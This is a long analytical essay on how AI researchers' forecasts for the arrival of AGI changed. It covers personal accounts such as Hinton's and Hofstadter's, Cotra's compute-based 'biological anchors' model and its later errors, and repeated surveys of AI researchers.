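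OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 made Chan less sure of his view in 2018, because it used a large network and no especially clever techniques. GPT-2 convinced him in 2019. He had already heard the argument for scaling, including from people at OpenAI, but did not believe it until he saw a result. That result was fairly modest, since GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but was unreliable at almost everything else. Irpan and Aaronson changed their forecasts about a year later.

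### Geoffrey Hinton

The best-known change of mind is Hinton's. He helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He gave many interviews in those months. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* collects remarks from several of them, and his figures vary from one interview to another.

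| Date | Outlet | Earlier estimate, as he remembered it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less, with five not ruled out |
| 1 May 2023 | *New York Times* | 30 to 50 years or longer | none given |
| 3 May 2023 | Twitter | none given | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence |
| Spring 2023 | NPR | 30 to 50 years | much closer, "maybe only five" |

More than one source reports each figure, so the difference between 20 and 30 years is not one transcriber's error. Futurism and the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* both give the CBS figure as 20 to 50 years. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* repeats the *New York Times* figure of 30 to 50, and Musto reports the same range from NPR. The questions differed somewhat, since Hinton was talking about general-purpose AI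 on CBS and about machines becoming smarter than people, which could come later, in the *New York Times*. But on NPR he gave 30 to 50 years for artificial general intelligence, so the difference in wording doesn't fully explain the gap.

Accounts also differ on when Hinton changed his mind. The *New York Times* placed it in 2022. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023 that it had happened over the previous few months, and a year later he told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that he began to see the danger in the spring of 2023. A gradual change could fit all three accounts. Hinton names GPT-4 as one cause, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023, so any change in 2022 must have started with something else.

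Hinton tested GPT-4 with a puzzle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow, which works, though most people would paint them white. Hinton had not thought GPT-4 could solve the puzzle, because the answer requires some grasp of fading and of time.

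Hinton's main argument is a comparison of the models with the brain. Large language models have about a trillion connections and the brain has about a hundred trillion, yet GPT-4 stores far more facts than any person. Hinton infers that the models' learning procedure may be better than the brain's. Digital models can also share what they learn. Ten thousand copies can each train on different data and then average the changes to their connections, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly to someone else. These conclusions were a large change for Hinton, who had assumed for decades that making artificial networks more like the brain would improve them.

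The argument gives good reason to think that machines could eventually outdo people, but little evidence about when. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the number of facts it can produce doesn't show that it learns better than people from the same experience. The one puzzle it solved is also weak evidence, since Hinton doesn't report how many similar puzzles it failed.

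Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that Hinton, speaking on CBS in April 2025, thought AGI could arrive in ten years or less. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* gives his range for superintelligent AI as 4 to 19 years and calls this a significant acceleration. That is true compared with his 2023 CBS interview, but his tweet of May 2023 gave 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. Counted from April 2025, 4 to 19 years means 2029 to 2044, only a year later than the range in the tweet.

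### Yoshua Bengio, Douglas Hofstadter and François Chollet

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, changed his public position within months. In May 2023, AI Business described his view of Hinton's warnings as neutral. He saw no solid argument against risks as large as Hinton described, but thought that excessive fear could be paralysing. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and many colleagues had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a few decades. He attributed the change to ChatGPT and similar systems, whose conversation people found hard to tell from a human's. The two ranges overlap at "decades", so his testimony is clearer about the direction of the change than about its size.

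Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and self-reference, explained in a podcast in the summer of 2023 why he had changed his mind. He had always believed that machines could match human intelligence in principle, but thought it too far away to worry about. By the time of the podcast, he wavered between expecting it in five years, expecting it in twenty, and having no idea. He described a series of blows, starting with chess and Go and continuing with translation and fluent answers to difficult questions. The design of the language models troubled him most. He had believed that deep thought needs loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, but these networks pass signals in only one direction to produce each word.

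Unlike most of these researchers, Hofstadter had recently put his earlier opinion in print. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he reported asking GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel and getting a time of just over 18 hours. He concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. The podcast came only about a year later, so readers can be fairly sure that his opinion changed.

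Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, had the more specific objection that making language models larger would not enable them to deal with new problems. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorised answers are little help. For years the scores were consistent with his objection. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024.

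In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, or 87.5% when it used far more compute. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called this a surprising and important jump and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He added that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not AGI. He had not predicted when a system would reach this score, so any change in his forecast can't be measured.

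Chollet does not accept that o3 refuted his earlier claim. He thinks o3 succeeded because it searches through possible lines of reasoning while working on a puzzle, and that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same score. GPT-4o's low score supports his view. But a forecaster who accepted everything he said about large models in early 2024 would still have been badly surprised by o3's score that December.

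### The accounts side by side

| Person | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | What moved them | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 50% by 2050, 10% by 2045 (2015) | 50% by 2045, 10% by 2028 (2024) | Learning without labels, GPT-3, success of larger models | Image and language |
| Aaronson | Possibly thousands of years (2009) | Major change possible within a decade (2023) | GPT-3 and similar models | Language |
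| Chan | Median 2050 to 2060 (for 2018, recalled) | Probably by 2035 (2024) | GPT-2, after a Dota 2 system | Language, after games |
| Hinton | 20 to 50 or 30 to 50 years (recalled) | 5 to 20 years (2023) | GPT-4 | Language and reasoning |
| Bengio | Decades or centuries (recalled) | A few years to a few decades (2023) | ChatGPT | Language |
| Hofstadter | Too far away to worry about | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 (2023) | Fluent language, after chess and Go | Language, after games |
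| Chollet | No date; larger models would not solve new problems | No date; o3 a major advance (2024) | o3's score on ARC | Reasoning |

Language models were the main reason these researchers changed their forecasts. Only Irpan gives images an important role, and he was referring to how models learn to recognise them. Nobody in the table credits DALL-E or DALL-E 2, although image generators impressed the public as much as anything in those years. One likely reason is that these researchers were forecasting general intelligence and saw conversation and reasoning as better signs of it than drawing.

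### Researchers who had expected rapid progress

Some people say that none of this surprised them. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls that within half a year of GPT-3's release, researchers were rushing to explain that they had predicted it all along. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, so it matters what each person wrote beforehand.

Branwen published his case for scaling in 2020. In 2022 he made a long list of predictions for the next two years, and he later added notes on how they turned out. He expected generators to master video next, then music, and companies had released impressive systems for both by 2024. He suggested mathematics as a possible surprise, since language models, written-out reasoning and search through possible proofs seemed ready to be combined. He expected no major progress in self-driving cars, but Waymo then expanded its driverless taxi service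 to several American cities. He hoped for a large successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. He reports that Google dropped that line of research in its hurry to answer ChatGPT.

He was therefore right about the general direction but often wrong about what would happen next. He admits that nobody foresaw the rise of diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind DALL-E 2, and says he has not seen anyone claim afterwards that they did. He was also interested for years in automated searches for better network designs, which he now regards as a waste of compute compared with scaling up a standard design.

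Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It describes one possible course of events, year by year. The scenario includes models that handle images as well as text, enormous public excitement, chatbots that many people talk to, competition over computer chips, and "bureaucracies" in which several copies of a model pass work to one another. Developers later built systems like these bureaucracies, which they call agents.

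The scenario also contains errors. Kokotajlo was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, which he had AI playing at the level of human experts in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a system that ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league. He also gave propaganda a larger role than it has had so far, with the internet dividing into separate political territories.

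A detailed scenario like Kokotajlo's is hard to score fairly, because readers remember the parts that came true and he attached no probabilities to most of the individual events. Still, a person who read it in 2021 would have been better prepared for the next three years than someone who read the sceptics. He has changed his dates for AGI several times since then, most recently moving them slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group he leads.

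The evidence about staff at the leading laboratories is patchier. People who followed the field closely often say that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind expected AGI in the second half of the 2020s and saw the recent progress coming. They usually cite remarks in interviews and on Twitter. One well-documented case is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028. In 2023, he still gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2028. His forecast barely moved, while almost everyone else's moved toward it. However, he was forecasting only the date, and DeepMind spent most of the decade after his post on games and reinforcement learning, with less work on language.

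Other claims rest on private documents. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, has said that he wrote down his belief in scaling in about 2017, but outsiders could not read it then. OpenAI's spending is better evidence, because the company paid for GPT-3's training before anyone knew what the model would be able to do. Its leaders evidently thought the gamble worthwhile, but they might have taken it even if they thought success fairly unlikely. GPT-3's own developers doubted that text prediction alone would be enough.

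In 2020, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, both known for work on AI risk, forecast that AGI was around thirty years away, yet they were not much surprised by the progress that followed. An accurate forecast of the next two years is therefore only weak evidence for the same person's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, gave critics of scaling their most quoted example in a podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, everybody knows that the object will move too. LeCun thought that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it became. He joked that even "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

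ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered the question correctly. Their training data may have included discussions of LeCun's example, which was public by then, but the models also handle variations with other objects and furniture. His claim was about what text could teach in principle, and he was wrong about this example. Writers rarely state that an object on a table moves with the table, but they constantly describe events in which this happens, and a model can apparently learn the pattern from those descriptions.

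LeCun's general position does not depend on the table. He thinks that human-level intelligence needs an internal model of the physical world that can predict the results of actions, and that a child builds one from a flood of sight and touch that text can't replace. He has also argued that models which produce one token at a time must go wrong in long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of being a serious error, an answer of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance of containing none:

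0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors occur independently and that a model can never recover from one. Models such as o1 often correct mistakes in their own reasoning. Errors do accumulate over long tasks, so the difficulty is real, but the argument does not show that it is permanent.

LeCun has acted on his opinion that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that develops models of the physical world, and he still held that opinion in 2026. His disagreement with Hinton about danger does not depend on when machines become smarter than people. AI Business reports that he told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that machines would not dominate people simply because they were smarter.

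Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former professor at New York University, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that neural networks are good at rough approximations but unreliable where mistakes have serious consequences, and that the scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding. He also pointed out that a model can predict words well without understanding them. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules.

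The following month, Google announced PaLM and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and critics have mocked the title ever since. Marcus replies that they read only the title. He had named particular obstacles, chiefly truthfulness and reliable reasoning, and had never said that all progress would stop. He was making the same case in 2026.

The defence is partly fair. Models kept inventing facts for years after the essay, and the warning about scaling laws was sound. But the essay encouraged readers to expect disappointing results from larger networks, and the next two years' results were much better than that. Reasoning, one of the obstacles Marcus named, had improved a great deal by the end of 2024. He also gave no score or date that could have proved him wrong, so each side can cite the same results as support.

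The reasoning models of 2024 further complicate the argument. Developers trained them by rewarding correct answers, and some systems use ordinary programs to calculate or check their work. Marcus can say he asked for this kind of addition. Those who believed in scaling can answer that the systems still rely mainly on a large neural network. Both descriptions are accurate, but a forecaster could not have derived a date from either.

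### Memory and selection

Most of the earlier forecasts in these accounts come from memory. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed in 1975 that such memories are unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, they asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

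If the same bias affects AI researchers, they will remember their old forecasts as closer to the truth, and their accounts will understate how much they changed. But people who describe changing their minds have a reason to exaggerate the change, since a bigger one makes a better story and a stronger warning. Nobody can tell from the accounts alone which effect is larger. The lower ends of Hinton's two ranges differ by ten years, which gives some idea of how imprecise these recollections are. Chan acknowledges the problem and says only what he would probably have answered in 2018.

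Researchers' accounts of their past forecasts also leave things out. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. In his 2023 interviews, Hinton described having underestimated AI and hardly mentioned this forecast, which was too early. Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, complained that the CBS programme made almost no effort to press Hinton on his facts.

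Published accounts can make large changes in forecasts look more common than they were, because researchers who changed their minds have something to report, while those who still think what they thought in 2018 seldom publish a post to say so. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, only 100 moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. If half of those 100 and 2% of the other 900 wrote about their forecasts, readers would find 50 accounts of a large change and 18 of little or none. Nearly three-quarters of the accounts would describe a large change, though only a tenth of the field had made one.

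The accounts are also not independent of one another. A reader told Chan that his changes could almost serve as a summary of how the average person working on AI risk in the San Francisco Bay Area had changed their views. People in such a circle see the same results, but they also read each other's posts. *Updating my AI timelines* tries to correct for this "bandwagon effect" and still ends with a large revision, to a median of about 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. The attempt is honest, but it does little to solve the problem because nobody knows how big the correction should be.

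Personal accounts are much better evidence than surveys of why researchers changed their forecasts. A survey can show that the average forecast date moved, but not that Irpan had been worried about labels, Chan had been waiting for fundamental insights, or Hofstadter had thought a mind needs loops. Each believed that AI lacked something specific, and each saw a model succeed without it. Their stated reasons may not be the whole cause, but they are specific enough for others to examine.

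Dated forecasts show what researchers thought at the time without relying on their memory. Irpan's figures from 2020 and Hofstadter's article from 2022 were public before either man changed his mind. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, arranged for forecasts of benchmark scores to be recorded in advance so that he could grade them later. Cotra had a written record to work from in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, because in 2020 she had published a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and the model that produced it.

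## A compute-based forecast and its revision

Cotra's 2020 model compares the training compute that transformative AI would need with the amount that the richest developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the first year when that developer could afford enough. She built the model for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where she worked, to help it judge whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was a serious possibility. People usually call the model "biological anchors" because it estimates the compute needed by comparison with brains, genomes and evolution.

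In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra said that AI would count as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model forecasts when a developer could afford to train a single AI system that would have this effect once many copies were at work. Transformative AI itself could come sooner if several specialised systems were enough, or later if developers had the computers but not the right training data.

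### Estimating the compute required

In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had already asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, and their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because someone who owns such a computer still has to find the program to run on it, which in machine learning means paying for training.

Cotra's estimate starts with how much computation the brain does. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, fires about once a second, and her central assumption is that each firing is equivalent to between one and ten arithmetic operations. This comes to roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. There are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so the processes inside a neuron would have to involve about a thousand times as much computation as those in a synapse to change the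 total much. The figure draws on a separate report for Open Philanthropy by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ operations for each second it runs. Such a model might not have to do everything a person can, which would reduce the requirement by a factor of ten. But engineers' designs are often worse than evolution's (she compares cameras with eyes), so she increased it by a factor of about a hundred.

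The cost of training depends on how many examples the model needs and how long each one lasts. Cotra calls the second quantity the horizon length. It is the amount of experience a model has to go through before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning a difficult game from scratch might have one of many hours. The calculation is then:

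training compute = operations per second × number of examples × seconds per example

The report's central figure was about 22 trillion examples. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, this gives:

10¹⁶ × (2.2 × 10¹³) × 32 ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is over 20 million times the compute used for GPT-3. With a horizon of one year, the result is 7 × 10³⁶. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, or even whether a brain-sized network was the right comparison, so she spread her probability over six anchors.

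| Anchor | Assumption about the training needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
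| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with very long examples | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Taken at face value, the lifetime anchor implies a requirement of only about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds), three times what GPT-3 used. The evolution anchor implies around 10⁴¹. Cotra told Filan that the full range of estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

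### Projecting what developers could afford

Cotra projected the supply side from simple trends. She assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would then buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and spending would keep growing until one run cost about 1% of the United States' GDP. Better algorithms would also halve the compute needed for a given result about every two and a half years, or progress of roughly 30% a year.

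*Biological Anchors* reports that combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's personal forecast was similar, with a median of about 2050.

### The revision of August 2022

| | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which the chance reaches 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
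| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the top four were changes in her own reasoning. The most important was a lower bar for "transformative". In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research itself would be enough. If people working alone would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, and programming gives quick feedback, so the horizon could be shorter.

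A reader objected that people are not the main constraint on AI research. Researchers had set records on MATH and MMLU by using fairly simple, known methods with enormous amounts of compute, and an automated researcher would have to wait for the same computers. This is a good reason to doubt the tenfold speed-up. Some speed-up would remain, since better ideas can still get more out of a fixed supply of machines.

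Cotra's next reason was that the first transformative systems might not need to learn new skills efficiently. She had expected that training this ability would require long examples, which had pushed her estimate of the horizon up to several hours. She no longer thought this training was necessary, though she had seen little sign in two years that the compute it required was falling.

She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain might be enough. Its horizon would be about one second instead of 32, so it would need about a thirtieth of the compute. She stopped treating spending and research progress as fixed trends, because if AI products earn money, investors will pay for more research, and early systems may do some of that research.

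Evidence from new models contributed less to the revision. Deep learning had continued to progress, but Cotra had already given an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of compute, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Scores on some benchmarks had also risen much faster than forecasters predicted. She counted this as a reason for earlier dates but was unsure how much weight to give it, because her model implies very little about what an AI system should be able to do in any particular year.

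The last reason was that Cotra corrected an error unrelated to progress since 2020. She had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought that year. Her ten-year revision is therefore a poor measure of how much the models of 2020 to 2022 surprised her, because the same arguments would have led her to most of it in 2020 if she had thought of them then.

Cotra also gave some reasons to expect slower progress. She was surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models, for instance as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and thought the models might be less useful than they looked. ChatGPT came out four months after she wrote this. She also noted that, after Chinchilla, a brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed. In her report, a model a thousand times larger needed about 250 times as much data, but the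 new result implied that it needed a thousand times as much.

Readers found this second consideration odd, since the old way of training still worked and a better one could hardly make AI harder to build. Chinchilla's effect on a forecast depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. It reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss, but Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and under Chinchilla a model of that size needed more compute to train. A method that can treat a gain in efficiency as a reason to expect slower progress relies too much on its anchor.

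Cotra still disagreed with some claims common among people who expected transformative AI sooner. She did not expect a sudden jump from discovering some deep core of intelligence, and she gave only about a 15% chance that training the first transformative model would cost less than $10 billion.

The rise in her new probabilities also slowed strangely fast after 2040, from almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 to only one point a year until 2050. Someone who held this forecast and reached 2040 without transformative AI would give it just a 20% chance of arriving in the next decade. Cotra defended the general pattern by arguing that spending was growing too fast to last. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* supports her. It estimates that training costs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and mid-2022, and at that rate the cost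 of a run would rise from $1 billion to 1% of GDP, or $233 billion, in about five years. But nobody can know that this growth in spending will end close to 2040, so the slowdown in her probabilities should be more gradual.

Cotra acknowledged the social pressures on her forecast. Most of the people she spent time with expected transformative AI soon, and for two years they had told her that her dates were too late, while hardly anyone said they were too early. She also had a reason to revise her forecast too little, since a large change would make her earlier work look unreasonable.

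### Davidson's model and the report card

Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in 2023. It includes the feedback Cotra had described, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The new median is close to Cotra's 2040, but the two forecasts are not independent. Alexander writes, in a passage reposted on a page headed *Ajeya Cotra*, that some of her revision came from reading Davidson's work.

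In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra, and Alexander used them for his post-mortem. The figures below are yearly multiples, so 3.0 means a tripling every year. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
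|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The 2.8 is simply 3.6 divided by 1.3.)

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up well. Alexander credits Cotra with more or less predicting the huge construction of data centres that followed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, had already found that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubles about every two and a half years, the same rate Cotra assumed. For chips typical of AI research, the doubling time was just over two years. The forecasts left out the length of training runs, which increased.

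Algorithmic progress was much further off. It ran at about 200% a year against an assumed 30%, and the difference compounds:

3.0⁵ = 243, while 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7

After five years, better algorithms had made each unit of compute about 65 times as effective as the forecast implied. This accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from different years until each was as accurate as AlexNet, a system from 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought this one was probably too fast for transformative AI, which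 researchers could not yet aim at directly as they could a narrow benchmark.

Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error. Halving every 16 months is progress of 68% a year, or about a 13-fold gain over five years, still far below 243. Most of the mistake came from relying on AlexNet's task. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019, unlike improving the best language models. Alexander cites later research showing that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

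When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this fits current opinion, but the agreement can't confirm the model, since current opinion may also be wrong. His statement that Cotra's date was twenty years too late also depends on current opinion being right. The growth rates can be checked against what happened, but the date can't be checked until transformative AI arrives or clearly fails to.

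### Precision and guesswork

Critics had long complained that the model made a guess look rigorous. One early user of Cotra's spreadsheet changed the inputs to values they found more reasonable and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters must be choosing inputs to fit their intuition. The user said the reverse had happened, and that working with the model had changed their intuition.

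*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also argues that suitable adjustments would make the forecast later and much more uncertain, and that the report had hardly reduced the uncertainty people already had. The point about uncertainty has held up, but growth rates since 2020 favour an earlier date. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident, because Cotra entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

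The guess about the brain affects the forecast date less than it seems to, though more than Alexander allows. At the growth Cotra assumed, a tenfold error in the compute required moves the date by about 1.8 years. Her three neural-network anchors ran very roughly from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, a range that moves the date by about 13 years, or more once spending slows. Alexander points out that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same forecast, though he admits that this may have been luck.

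He also thinks recent evidence rules out the shortest horizon. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that they can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR's figure describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes the examples used to train it. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now complete tasks that take people hours, which if anything suggests short training examples are more adequate than Cotra assumed in 2020.

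Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. Alexander sees no such method so far, but he gives Yudkowsky credit for the broader argument that AI could come early, either because deep learning worked sooner than expected or because researchers found something better.

The best defence of the model is that it was specific enough for people to trace its errors. A researcher who says "about 2050" from instinct can later say only that 2050 seems too late. Cotra published her inputs, so Crox could replace them one at a time and find that algorithmic progress was the main problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist had partly anticipated this criticism by pointing out that a complicated forecast might depend on one or two numbers and that Cotra's was based on a single paper about image classifiers.

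That defence covers only the inputs that someone can measure. Five years of data can correct a growth rate, but no amount of data on spending or algorithms will show whether a transformative model needs 10³¹ or 10³⁶ FLOP. A more recent forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, instead uses METR's measurements of coding tasks to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers. Its forecasters can compare the trend in those measurements with each new model, but they still have to guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it could replace those engineers.

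## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Few AI researchers have built anything like Cotra's model, but many will name a date for human-level AI when asked. Survey teams asked researchers nearly the same question five times between 2016 and 2024. They reached people who would never publish a post about their timelines, and they recorded what respondents thought that year, so the results don't rely on people recalling their past views.

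Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the second, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and AI Impacts ran the other three. All five surveys were sent to researchers who had recently published at leading conferences. The first three drew on two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the last two added four more venues.

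| When respondents answered | Answers and response rate | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| September to October 2019 | 524 (20%), of which 296 usable | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 | 41 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
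| October 2023 | 2,778 (about 15%) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 usable | Every task, as in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the last survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. The 2042 date comes from a Hungarian-language press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio also gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, where Grace and her co-authors gave 2060, but the one-year difference does not affect the trend.

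The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed from 2016 to 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months.

Older polls had often produced earlier dates. The 170 people who answered the *Future progress in artificial intelligence* poll in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 2040, but they were forecasting an easier milestone, and many of them had attended conferences on general AI that the pollsters organised. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 such surveys going back to 1972. Most of the surveys' combined dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but in surveys from 2016 onwards most fell between 2040 and 2070. Researchers' forecasts had therefore been getting later, if anything, before large language models arrived.

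### Who answers

Between 79% and 90% of the people invited did not reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but they could only compare observable characteristics, not the opinions of people who never replied. In 2019, respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities and had fewer citations.

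Such a bias would distort the forecast date more than the change between surveys. If people who expect HLMI soon are always more likely to answer, every survey will give too early a date, but the difference between two surveys could still be about right. The change would be misleading only if the kind of person who answers had changed. Nobody can rule out that this happened after ChatGPT's release, when the subject became fashionable.

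One known change in the sample probably had the opposite effect. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team warned that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences used to find respondents. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. If their staff do too, underrepresenting them makes the 2042 date later than it would otherwise be.

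### How hundreds of answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and most never named the year 2047 or any single year for the field as a whole. Half of them received the fixed-probabilities question, which asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received the fixed-years question, which asks for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

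Analysts then draw a smooth curve for each person, showing how their probability rises from year to year. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, and chooses the numbers that bring the curve closest to the person's three answers. For each future year, the analysts then average everyone's probabilities. The group's date is the first year in which this average reaches 50%.

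Averaging can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose five researchers give these chances of HLMI by 2047:

95%, 90%, 35%, 20%, 10%

The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date. Yet three of the five think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then, and none of the five put the chance at exactly 50%. If the analysts used the median instead, the group's chance for 2047 would be 35% and its date would be later.

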